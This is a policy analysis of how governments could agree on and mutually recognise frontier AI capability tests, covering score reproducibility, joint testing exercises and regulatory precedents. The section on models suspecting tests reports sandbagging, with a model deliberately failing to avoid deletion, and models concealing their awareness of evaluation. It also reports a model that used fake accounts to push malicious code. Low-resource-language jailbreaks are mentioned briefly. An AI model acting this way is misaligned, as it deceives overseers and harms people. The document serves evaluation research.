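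The Chinese plan competes most directly with Altman's "US-led international forum", which would reward countries that follow its rules with access to technology. Chinese developers already publish strong models that anyone can download without joining a forum, so access to American technology would have to be considerably better to attract a country with little money. Because anyone can download these models, China can offer access without conditions, but it can't easily use that access to make countries follow a test standard.

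China could still use the same test as other countries even if it had a separate organisation. It has repeatedly opposed "exclusive groups" in AI governance, but its action plan supports standards work at ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. In 2024 it also turned ISO's standard for managing AI systems into a Chinese national standard. If NIST took a testing draft to ISO, Chinese experts could amend it and Beijing could then adopt an international standard, even if Americans had written most of it. OpenAI's plan gives China no such role because its list of drafters leaves out Chinese institutions.

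### What the United Nations has set up

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, both limited to non-military AI. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals, not government representatives. No more than two can share a nationality. The panel reviews evidence and writes an annual report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". So it could report that a popular cyber benchmark fails to predict real attacks, but it couldn't recommend that governments block a model with a given score.

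The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments, including those that belong to no testing network, can use the meetings to say what they want from testing, but the chairs produce a summary rather than a binding text.

The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. An American delegate objected that the panel overstepped the UN's role. Although the vote didn't concern test methods, it suggests that Washington would find it hard to present its own standard as the world's choice. It also shows that most governments will support a scientific body that the United States opposes when joining places no burden on them.

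Altman made his appeal for common standards at the Security Council on 23 September. The Council is the only part of the UN that could make a testing rule compulsory for every country. A binding resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so either the United States or China could block it. Neither is likely to allow a rule that would restrict its own laboratories.

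A narrower resolution might have a chance. In 2004 the Council unanimously ordered all countries to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors. The protocol that Bessent described in May had a similar aim for powerful AI models. A Council resolution on that model could require governments to make developers protect unreleased models from theft. Officials would need a capability evaluation to decide which models are dangerous enough to protect, and this would give the two rivals a practical reason to agree on one. (The approach breaks down for open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal.)

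### What developing countries want from a test

Most developing countries have had no part in writing AI rules. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, while seven rich countries, including the United States and Britain, belonged to all.

These countries want practical help as well as representation. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build up their AI skills and infrastructure, with more than 140 co-sponsors. The United States co-sponsored it, and China had co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March. For testing, such help would mean trained staff, computing power and access to models, so that a country could check claims about a model for itself.

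The computing need not be expensive. Ten attempts at The Last Ones, each limited to 100 million tokens, would cost at most $10,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens. It costs far more to build the simulated network and employ people who can tell whether a strange result comes from the model or from a broken test. A public standard that included a working copy of the test would save a small institute most of the cost of building its own.

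Many developing countries share India's need for tests in local languages. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of these languages got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have since improved their safeguards, so the figures don't describe current models, but they give an idea of how much an English-only test can miss.

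These countries also have a commercial interest. Cheap open-weight models let a hospital or a small company use AI without paying an American developer, and many of the best are Chinese. If an American standard led governments to reject those models, the United States would have to show that it was protecting users rather than American sales. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek makes that harder to show, because it mixed serious security findings with questions about political narratives and market share.

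Kenya, the Network's only African member, works with American and British testers but also signed the September call. It may therefore be a better guide than UN speeches to what African governments would accept.

### Can a standard work without China?

A coalition could write a standard without China, but Chinese developers make the best open-weight models. A developer that hasn't agreed to the standard can publish a dangerous model without testing it, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

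If the American lead is about eight months, as the Institute for Progress estimated, a Chinese developer would reach the level of Mythos Preview around December 2026. That estimate is for general capability, so it is a poor guide to when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, and the best Chinese model may not be open-weight. But if a model that good at cyberattacks were released with open weights, attackers could run it without the filters and access limits that Anthropic used.

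Supporters of a coalition standard can reply that testers don't need a Chinese developer's permission to test its open-weight model. In some ways they can test it better than a closed American model, because they can retrain it to stop refusing requests, run it for as long as they like and let other laboratories repeat the work on exactly the same weights. A trillion parameters stored at half a byte each take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, and any member of the Network could rent such a server.

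This is a strong reply if the standard is meant to warn people. A good test in the first week after release would show banks and hospitals which attacks to prepare for, and governments could keep the model out of their own systems. But the reply is weak if the standard is meant to stop dangerous models from spreading, because the testers start only when the weights are public. They also can't test the models that Chinese laboratories keep for internal research, so they would learn little about China's progress towards RSI.

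Foreign governments would still have some influence over Chinese developers that want customers abroad. The EU's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. A Chinese company that offers such a model in Europe has to evaluate it under Article 55, whether or not Beijing supports the standard. But the company could leave the European market, and Europeans could still download the weights.

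The opposite worry is that a standard would slow down only the countries that follow it. Trump has said that slowing AI development would help China catch up. The delay from testing alone looks modest. A 30-day review is about an eighth of an eight-month lead, and the developer can keep working on its next model during the review. A threshold that stopped a company from training or using a model for a year would be a much more serious setback, and American companies would reasonably want China to accept the same limit.

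A coalition could also start without China and admit it later. The Basel Committee published its first international capital standard for banks in 1988, when its members were rich countries. China joined in 2009, and its regulators then helped revise the rules. This shows that a standard set by a small group can become acceptable to more countries, but a 21-year wait would be too long to be useful for AI.

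The coalition could make it easier for China to join sooner by publishing its method, describing dangerous capabilities without naming countries, and submitting the text to ISO. It would also have to let China change part of the standard, since a rival that gains little from a shared standard would rather keep its own, as in the game with two standards. Chinese negotiators might use the talks to delay or weaken the standard, so the coalition would do better to keep using its existing version in the meantime.

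The two countries could begin by testing an older Chinese open-weight model that both already have. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could agree on a method, each run it on that model, and compare their scores. Neither would need access to the other's secrets, and Washington would learn little about China's newest models. If the scores differed, the testers would have to work out whether the cause was the method, the elicitation or chance.

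## Whether two laboratories testing one model get the same answer

If CAISI and a foreign institute test the same model and report different scores, the cause could be chance, a difference in how they ran the test, or a difference between the copies of the model they received. A government that wants to rely on someone else's result needs to know which. Chance is the easiest to deal with, because testers can calculate how large its effect is likely to be.

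### 62 passes in London, 54 in Tokyo

Suppose laboratories in London and Tokyo each run 100 tasks on one model, which passes 62 in London and 54 in Tokyo. This gap of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The standard error of a pass rate, roughly how far chance usually moves it, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the rate and *n* the number of tasks. This is about 5 percentage points for each laboratory, so the standard error of the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. Two laboratories doing exactly the same thing would differ by at least 8 points about a quarter of the time.

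This harmless gap becomes a dispute when a threshold falls between the two scores. If extra safeguards apply from 60%, the model needs them according to London's result but not Tokyo's. Suppose the true rate is 58%, halfway between the two scores. The table shows how often the laboratories would reach opposite verdicts by chance alone.

| Tasks per laboratory | Standard error of each score | Chance of opposite verdicts |
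|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 points | 47% |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 19% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 4% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. That may be practical for multiple-choice questions, but it isn't for simulated attacks like The Last Ones, which take weeks of work to build.

A margin around the threshold would require less testing. The laboratories could agree that, with 100 tasks, a score below 50% is under the threshold, a score of 70% or more is over it, and anything in between means running more tasks. Scores of 62% and 54% would then both lead to more tasks. If the model's true rate were 58%, one laboratory would put it under the threshold and the other over it less than once in a thousand times. A cautious government could instead apply the safeguards from 50% upwards. This would avoid the wait for more results, but it would also apply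 them to a model with a true rate of 45% about 18% of the time.

These sums treat the two sets of tasks as separate random samples. If both laboratories ran the same 100 tasks, they can learn more by comparing the results task by task. Suppose the model solved 50 tasks in both places, another 12 only in London and another 4 only in Tokyo. The totals are still 62 and 54, but the standard error of the difference falls to about 4 points. The totals alone could not show that the 8-point gap is about two standard errors, which is a good reason to look for a difference in procedure.

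NIST distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in AI 800-3, a February 2026 report. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider range of questions they represent. Governments usually care about generalized accuracy. Repeating the same 100 tasks gives a more precise estimate of benchmark accuracy, but beyond a point only new tasks improve the estimate of generalized accuracy. NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results confuse different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty.

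### Three joint exercises

The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises, all mainly about method. The pilot came closest to answering whether laboratories agree. In it, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open-weight model, in October and November 2024, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

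On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model scored 96.4% at the American institute, 94.8% at the British and 89.9% at the Singaporean. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and found that the gap came from differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and in how many tokens they allowed for its reasoning. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. If the test had measured skill at cyberattacks, the same fault would have made the model look about six points less dangerous.

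A second exercise compared languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), released in Paris that February. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. A third exercise tested agents. Its results accompanied a Network meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise at length.

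| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members taking part | US, Britain and Singapore, with input from others | Australia, Britain, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea | The same nine |
| Who ran the main tests | All three | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan in one language each | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office for cyber |
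| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two unnamed open models for cyber |
| Material | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and 119 cyber puzzles |

The evidence that laboratories can reproduce each other's work is therefore thin. Only in the pilot did several institutes publish scores side by side for the same model and benchmark, and the Network conceded that GSM8K was probably saturated. Every capability test in the three exercises used an openly released model, so none shows what happens when two governments test an unreleased one with secret questions. The United States helped lead the pilot but isn't among the participants listed in the two later reports. (The cyber testers did use CAISI's version of one benchmark.)

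Taking part in an exercise also doesn't show that an institute could repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examined every member's role in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led each one also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

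### What makes the scores differ

Differences in elicitation, or how testers prompted the model, produced the largest gap in the pilot. The institutes used SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British and Singaporean testers gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3 and 77.5 respectively. The American testers asked it to reason step by step and spent longer refining the instructions, and it scored 82.7. The British and American margins of error were below half a point, so more questions wouldn't have closed the gap.

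A standard couldn't solve this by requiring testers to ask models for step-by-step reasoning. When the cyber testers in the agent exercise added such instructions, one model's average score on the Intercode benchmark fell from 67.5% to 62%. However, their overall statistical analysis found no significant effect from prompts.

Even an identical setting can have different effects. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Seah and colleagues found that raising it hurt the model they call E but hardly affected Model F, probably because the testers had restricted F's choice of words in other ways. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models. A reader can catch the slip only because the detailed results are there too.)

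The tools given to an agent had little effect on how often it succeeded. Testers took away the tool for running Python programs but left Python installed, and the agents often found another way to run it. Working without the tool took many more tokens, though, about 120 times as many for Model F on Intercode. Under a tight token limit, the agents could have succeeded much less often without it.

The right computing budget depends on the model. For E and F, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt added almost no successes, and most of the gains came before one million. Mythos Preview was still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. A budget fixed by a standard in 2025 would have been generous then and badly out of date a year later. A safer standard would have laboratories raise the budget until the score stops improving, and report when the money ran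 out before that point.

The number of attempts affects both the precision of a score and its meaning. Across ten attempts, Model F solved 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks on some tries but not others, so its pass@10 score, which counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds, would be much higher than its average. The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so for these models the remaining money would have been better spent on new tasks.

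Graders also disagree. In the fraud and data-leak tests, two language models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers then checked it. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. One judge treated moving money out of stolen accounts as an innocent request. In the London and Tokyo example, a judge that wrongly passed one failure in six would raise the number of passes from 54 to about 62, enough to produce the whole gap between the laboratories.

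The language of a test also changes the score. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English but generally within 10 to 15% of it. In the agent exercise, the better model behaved safely in 57% of English tasks and 47% of Farsi ones. But when the agents began a harmful task in Farsi, they often got only partway through because they couldn't use the translated tools. Canada's testers attributed this to a lack of skill, and expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

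The laboratories may not be testing the same model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, NAAIMES's guide of July 2026, warns that companies can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example by rounding its parameters to save memory or by limiting how much text it can read. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. That's a sensible check for a released model, but an unreleased one may have no published scores.

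Sometimes the test is broken. The instructions for one Intercode task said to open "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and this caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. Some of those tasks were still solvable, but a laboratory that reads its transcripts and repairs the files will get a higher score than one that doesn't.

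### The Network's paper and its guide

The Network's February 2026 paper, published by AISI, lists eight areas of agreement. Besides clear objectives, repeatable methods and stated uncertainty, members agreed that testers should:

- match the amount of elicitation to the purpose of the test
- check quality, for instance by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
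- consider different languages and cultures

These are good habits, but two institutes could follow all eight and still get 73 and 83 on SQuAD2.0.

The paper also leaves five questions open, and NIST called the consensus "preliminary". Whether tests need a risk model and what testers should publish are partly policy questions. The other three are what to do first when money is short, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

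The July guide is much closer to something a laboratory could follow. Before the main run, testers should write down their plan, try the test on a small amount of data and use statistics to decide how many questions they need. They should compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. Afterwards they should keep full transcripts and record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the test code and all the settings. They should also look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online or deleting a check it has failed.

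This would have helped with the pilot's GSM8K problem, because a tester in Singapore with the British transcripts and settings could have found the fault without weeks of meetings. But the guide lets testers choose their own prompts and budgets, so their results can still differ, though the differences are easier to explain.

Some members have since written about the open questions, according to AISI. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, while withholding details such as weapons questions and successful jailbreaks. France's institute would start from the decision a test is meant to inform, then run a light test and go deeper only if it finds something. Running a light test first saves money, but two institutes informing different decisions would design different tests.

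### NIST's drafts

NIST AI 800-2, the American draft on which the Network based its guide, has a wider audience and scope. NIST wrote it for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside testers, while the Network wrote mainly for outside testers. The draft also covers AI agents and how to analyse results, which the guide largely leaves out. The guide covers elicitation more fully, and says NIST calls it "performance optimisation".

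The two fit together well, and any disagreements between them seem too small to negotiate over. Neither sets a pass mark. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and asked which practices were established and which were still emerging. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew attention to research on how reliable agents are. An average score can hide unreliability, such as when an agent solves half the tasks only some of the time.

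By contrast, another NIST draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations, as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests (described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). The draft was open for comment until October. Its approach makes sense for a bank choosing a chatbot, but governments that want to compare results need at least a core set of common tests.

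### When the model suspects a test

Better procedures can't settle whether a model behaves the same way in the laboratory as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a British test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation examines how a model chooses to act, such as whether it deceives people or goes beyond its instructions, rather than what it can do.

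The 96% doesn't show that the test results were wrong. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it and behave the same anyway. The results are misleading if the model suspects a test more often in the laboratory than during real work, and acts differently when it does.

Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal workings. In 43% of audit transcripts, reviewers linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a substantive choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is right, because a regulator can't correct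 a score without knowing the direction of the error.

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, but Seah and colleagues saw the reverse in a few cases. In one, an agent agreed to create a fake identity for an official form and remarked that such simulations needed to be used responsibly. It may have been more willing to help because it didn't think the form was real.

The incident in AISI's cyber test in July 2026 had a similar element. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds,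 that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the test was a simulation. That seems right, because a model that can reach this belief on invalid grounds in a laboratory could do the same on a customer's network.

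Two laboratories that get broadly the same answer may still disagree about what it means, especially about why a model behaves well. Both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two explanations as improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

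This problem affects capability tests less. If a model takes over a network without cheating, it has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less conclusive, because a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself.

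If sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, became common, agreement between laboratories would be weaker evidence of what the model can do. Laboratories in London and Tokyo might both report 20% with small margins of error because the model had held back in both places. The model's written reasoning may not reveal that it held back. IAPS cites British tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

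Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to a model's internal workings. Evaluators could then look for signs of test awareness that don't appear in the model's written output, or alter its internal state and see whether its behaviour changes. This requires far more access than a chat window provides, and companies will be reluctant to give it to ten governments.

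### What is ready for a standard

A standard could already require every report to state basics such as the model version, the token limit, the number of attempts, the rule for counting a success and whether the safeguards were on. To explain a difference in scores, other laboratories would also need:

- the name of the company that served the model
- the prompts, tools and sampling settings, and how the tester chose them
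- the result for each task
- how often the grader agreed with human reviewers
- the margin of error, and any signs that the model recognised the test

The standard should also require testers to share full transcripts, though not always publicly. Where transcripts contain working attacks, one institute could show them to another in confidence, as the three institutes did with their harmless maths transcripts in 2024. Statistical rules are also ready to include, since the formulas are old and testers need only label each score clearly as an average or pass@k. Rules for grading and translation could follow once testers have better evidence about which judges work in which languages.

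A numerical threshold would be premature even if governments agreed on how much risk to accept. A limit of 60% has no fixed meaning when one tester's choice of prompts can move a score by nine points. The threshold would have to specify the test, its version, the budget and the grader.

A standard also can't yet specify how to prove that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts without failing on purpose, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. More failures would lower that limit, but they wouldn't correct for poor elicitation or deliberate failure. Testers can report how hard they tried and what they didn't find, but they can't certify that an attacker with better tools would find nothing.

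## How governments could accept each other's test results

Even if testers in London and Tokyo reconcile their procedures and get the same score, Japan's government still has to decide whether to act on a British report without running the test itself. Governments have for decades promised to accept each other's tests and inspections of telephones, drug factories and aircraft, and several of these promises between the United States and Europe failed.

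### How mutual recognition works

The agreement that the United States and the European Union signed in 1998 is a useful model because it spells out every step. Under the text of the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, recognition works like this:

1. Each side names "designating authorities", which choose the test bodies on its territory. NIST, CAISI's parent, chose some of the American ones.
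2. The authority makes sure that a body is competent, often through accreditation, and proposes it to the other side. The other side has 60 days to agree or object, and needs documented evidence to contest the body's competence.
3. Both sides add the body to a list. From then on, each accepts its reports or certificates for the products that the agreement covers.
4. The authority audits its bodies regularly. The two sides compare their auditing methods and can take part in each other's audits.
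5. Either side can challenge a listed body by giving written reasons. If two committees in turn fail to settle the matter within ten days each, the challenger can have the body suspended.

Results from before a suspension still count, unless a regulator has a reason such as safety to reject them. A regulator can also pull a dangerous product from sale immediately, whatever certificate it has, but must explain itself to the other side within fifteen days. (A similar clause covering exports would have obliged Washington to give its partners reasons for the June restrictions on Fable 5.)

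The two countries don't need identical rules. The agreement states that neither side has to accept the other's standards. Each side accepts only that a foreign laboratory can competently test against that side's requirements. *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), from the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, explains that a European body could inspect a medical device maker, or evaluate some lower-risk devices, against American requirements. Similarly, AISI could test a model in London against a Korean specification and send the report to Seoul, and Korea would keep its own threshold.

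A more ambitious kind of recognition lets any product that is legal in one country go on sale in the other. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, a study for the OECD, found only two examples, one within the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. For AI, it would require Europe to admit any model an American company could legally release at home.

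Recognition between two countries doesn't automatically extend to a third. If the United States accepts British test results and the United Kingdom accepts Japanese ones, the United States still doesn't have to accept Japan's. Ten countries would need 45 separate agreements to cover every pair, so a single agreement among all ten would save a lot of negotiating.

### Six sectors in 1998

The 1998 agreement covered six sectors, with very different outcomes.

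| Sector | What happened |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Began working in December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic interference | Began working in December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Worked from June 2000 until 2006, when new EU rules went beyond safety |
| Electrical safety | Never worked; the EU suspended it in 2003 |
| Drug-factory inspections | Never fully worked; a new version replaced it in 2017 |
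| Medical devices | Lapsed in 2003 |

Correia de Brito and colleagues estimate that the two sectors still working in 2016 covered about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had hoped to help. Telecommunications was fairly easy because the industry was already moving to international standards. Its parts also cross borders several times during manufacturing, so companies strongly wanted to avoid delays.

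Electrical safety failed in a dispute over who could judge a laboratory. The American workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, had to rely on European authorities to inspect European laboratories. It insisted on visiting them itself, and it rejected some applications because they were incomplete or weren't in English. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) responded by suspending the EU's side of the bargain. (Correia de Brito and colleagues write that nobody suspended this part of the agreement, but the decision itself shows otherwise.)

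The effort on medical devices stalled more slowly. The United States and the EU had three years to build confidence in each other's test bodies, but when that period ended in December 2001, neither was ready to list any, so they extended it by two years. During 2002 the FDA confirmed that one British and one German body met its criteria, and its staff joined European auditors on six inspections. One auditor and two officials from the EU attended the FDA's training courses in London that June. The effort lapsed in 2003.

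The American and European systems for regulating medical devices were too different for each side to accept the other's results. The FDA certified even low-risk devices, while European manufacturers could certify their own, and the two sides sorted devices into risk classes differently. Trade officials also negotiated the agreement but left the FDA to carry it out, and the agency complained that it didn't get enough money for the extra work. AI agreements could easily be split between agencies in the same way. For example, the Treasury might agree to accept British cyber tests, but the NSA might not want to rely on them.

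### Drug factories, the second attempt

The regulators later tried again with drug factories. In 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits of national inspectorates. The FDA then assessed each country separately, reviewing its conflict-of-interest rules, sample inspection reports and training records. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement I Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) explains that an inspectorate had to be "capable" but did not need procedures identical to the FDA's.

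The EU and the United States began recognizing each other's inspections of medicines manufacturers on 1 November 2017, starting with eight European authorities (EMA, *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase*, 2017). By July 2019 the agreement covered all 28 EU countries. Abdoo, an FDA official, reported in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019) that the FDA had postponed 157 inspections in Europe after reading information from its partners. These results are modest for an agreement the two sides first signed 21 years earlier. Abdoo also acknowledged that there was surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work.

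The FDA and European regulators rely on each other's factual findings about drug factories, but each decides for itself what to do about them. If inspectors find that a factory breaks the rules, its drugs may have to leave the European market while the FDA sends only a warning letter. Either side can also send its own inspectors at any time. A similar arrangement would suit capability tests well, because each government could set its own thresholds for acting on the results.

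But the FDA started with routine inspections. It is more cautious about inspections that help it decide whether to approve a new drug, and in 2023 it still wanted to study its partners' programmes thoroughly before sharing these inspections. Pre-deployment tests of AI models are more like approval inspections, at least when a model's release depends on the result.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on each other more heavily. An agreement in force since May 2011 gives Europe's regulator, EASA, three ways to treat an American approval, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement*. EASA can accept the approval as valid in Europe, issue its own approval without a technical review, or review selected parts of the design according to risk. In the years before the 737 MAX crashes, EASA was becoming less and less involved in these reviews.

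Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, partly because of flawed software and poor oversight. The European regulator, EASA, banned the aircraft on 12 March 2019, a day before the American regulator, the FAA, grounded it. According to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), EASA then insisted on certifying Boeing's design changes itself. It also wanted to review safety-critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, admitted that this was unpopular with his American colleagues.

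The aircraft returned to European service in January 2021, but EASA didn't resume its earlier review practices. Ky said in Bloomberg's *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears* that the agency would increase its independent review of American projects.

The relationship took about seven years to repair. In March 2026 Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters that the two agencies were working "as trustful partners". Shepardson, also of Reuters, reported that they have been working on an agreement to share data.

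EASA could take back part of the work because it still employed engineers who understood aircraft. A country that closed its AI testing team after accepting American results could not do the same. Political interference is also a risk. In January 2026 Trump threatened to withdraw approval from Canadian business jets unless Canada approved several American models. He could use AI test results as leverage in the same way.

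### Security products and measurements

Governments recognise each other's evaluations of security products, such as firewalls and smart cards, only up to a certain level. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating these products at levels from 1, the lightest check, to 7. Five governments, including those of the United States and Britain, agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's certificates, and about thirty countries now take part. At first they recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, and kept the limit at level 4 only for products evaluated against detailed security requirements that members had developed together. Above the limit, a government can insist on its own evaluation.

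AI testers could set a similar limit based on how close a result is to the threshold. In the earlier example with 100 tasks and a threshold of 60%, a government could accept foreign scores below 50% or scores of 70% and above, and run its own test only for scores in between. The Common Criteria arrangement also lets some members accept certificates without issuing any. The same rule for AI would suit countries that want results but can't yet run the tests.

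The United States and Canada cooperate even more closely on encryption products, which NIST and its Canadian partner have validated through a single programme since 1995. Accredited laboratories test a product, the two agencies review the report, and both countries accept the same certificate. US federal agencies must use validated products to encrypt sensitive information, and Taylor credits this kind of purchasing rule with building the market for such products.

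The drawback is that a certificate covers a specific version of a product, and in recent years companies have often waited more than a year to get certified. A company that fixes a security flaw may have to sell the repaired product without a certificate until the agencies review the change. Frontier developers, who release new versions every few months, would have this problem all the time.

National measurement institutes compare their results directly. In 1999 the institutes of 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise each other's measurements, and both NIST and its Chinese counterpart take part. In a "key comparison", laboratories measure the same object, such as a metal weight, and the organisers work out a reference value. A common way to check a laboratory's result is to calculate

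E = (x − r) / √(U² + V²),

where x is the laboratory's result, r is the reference value, and U and V are their 95% margins of error. If E is between −1 and 1, the result agrees with the reference value.

AI testers could do this with an open-weight model. Suppose the reference score is 60% with a margin of 2 percentage points. A laboratory that reports 57% with a margin of 4 gets an E of −0.67, which is acceptable. One that reports 54% with the same margin gets −1.34 and should look for a fault in its procedure. This check would have flagged a problem like the one in the Network's pilot exercise, but it can't detect an error that every laboratory makes. Unlike a metal weight, a language model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

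### Why some arrangements lasted

Mutual recognition doesn't legally require similar rules, but similar rules help a lot. In 2004 the United States and the EU added an agreement on marine equipment fairly easily because both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization. That year the European Commission also reviewed its other agreements and decided not to negotiate more with the United States where the underlying rules differed. The Network's testing guide gives AI testers some shared guidance, but it is far less detailed than the maritime rules.

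The regulators' own interest was probably just as important. The FDA's 2017 agreement on drug inspections succeeded with largely the same partners as the one that failed after 1998. The FDA had good reason to want the second agreement, because it could send the inspectors it saved to the many factories outside the United States and Europe. It had also spent several years watching its partners work. CAISI has a similar reason to cooperate, since British test results would let it cover more models on its small budget.

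The arrangements that lasted also let governments keep the right to do their own checks. The FDA can still inspect any factory, and governments can still demand their own evaluation of a high-security product. These rights make a government less dependent on its partner's honesty, but if it uses them too often, developers face duplicate tests again.

### What makes AI harder

Correia de Brito and colleagues write that these government agreements cover products that need a compulsory outside check before sale. No US statute requires such a check for a frontier model, and the EU's AI Act requires testing but has no certificate that an American body could issue. A traditional agreement would therefore have little to cover. Governments could still promise to accept each other's test reports when they buy AI for their own use. The encryption programme suggests that such a promise could give developers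 a strong reason to want a recognised test.

If governments recognized each other's test results, access would be easier to arrange because only one laboratory would need the unreleased model. But if Washington decides who tests first, as it did in its dispute with Britain in autumn 2026, that laboratory will usually be America's CAISI. Britain would then accept American results but produce few of its own for the United States to accept.

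Company secrets are easier to share than classified findings. A 2012 law lets the FDA share certain trade secrets with foreign regulators without the company's consent, if the foreign government has shown that it can protect them and agrees in writing to do so. Congress could give CAISI the same power. However, drug companies are legally required to admit FDA inspectors, whereas AI developers work with CAISI voluntarily and might share less if they expected CAISI to pass their information on. To receive classified findings, a partner government also needs cleared staff and an agreement to protect the information. Without these, it might get a certificate but not the report behind it.

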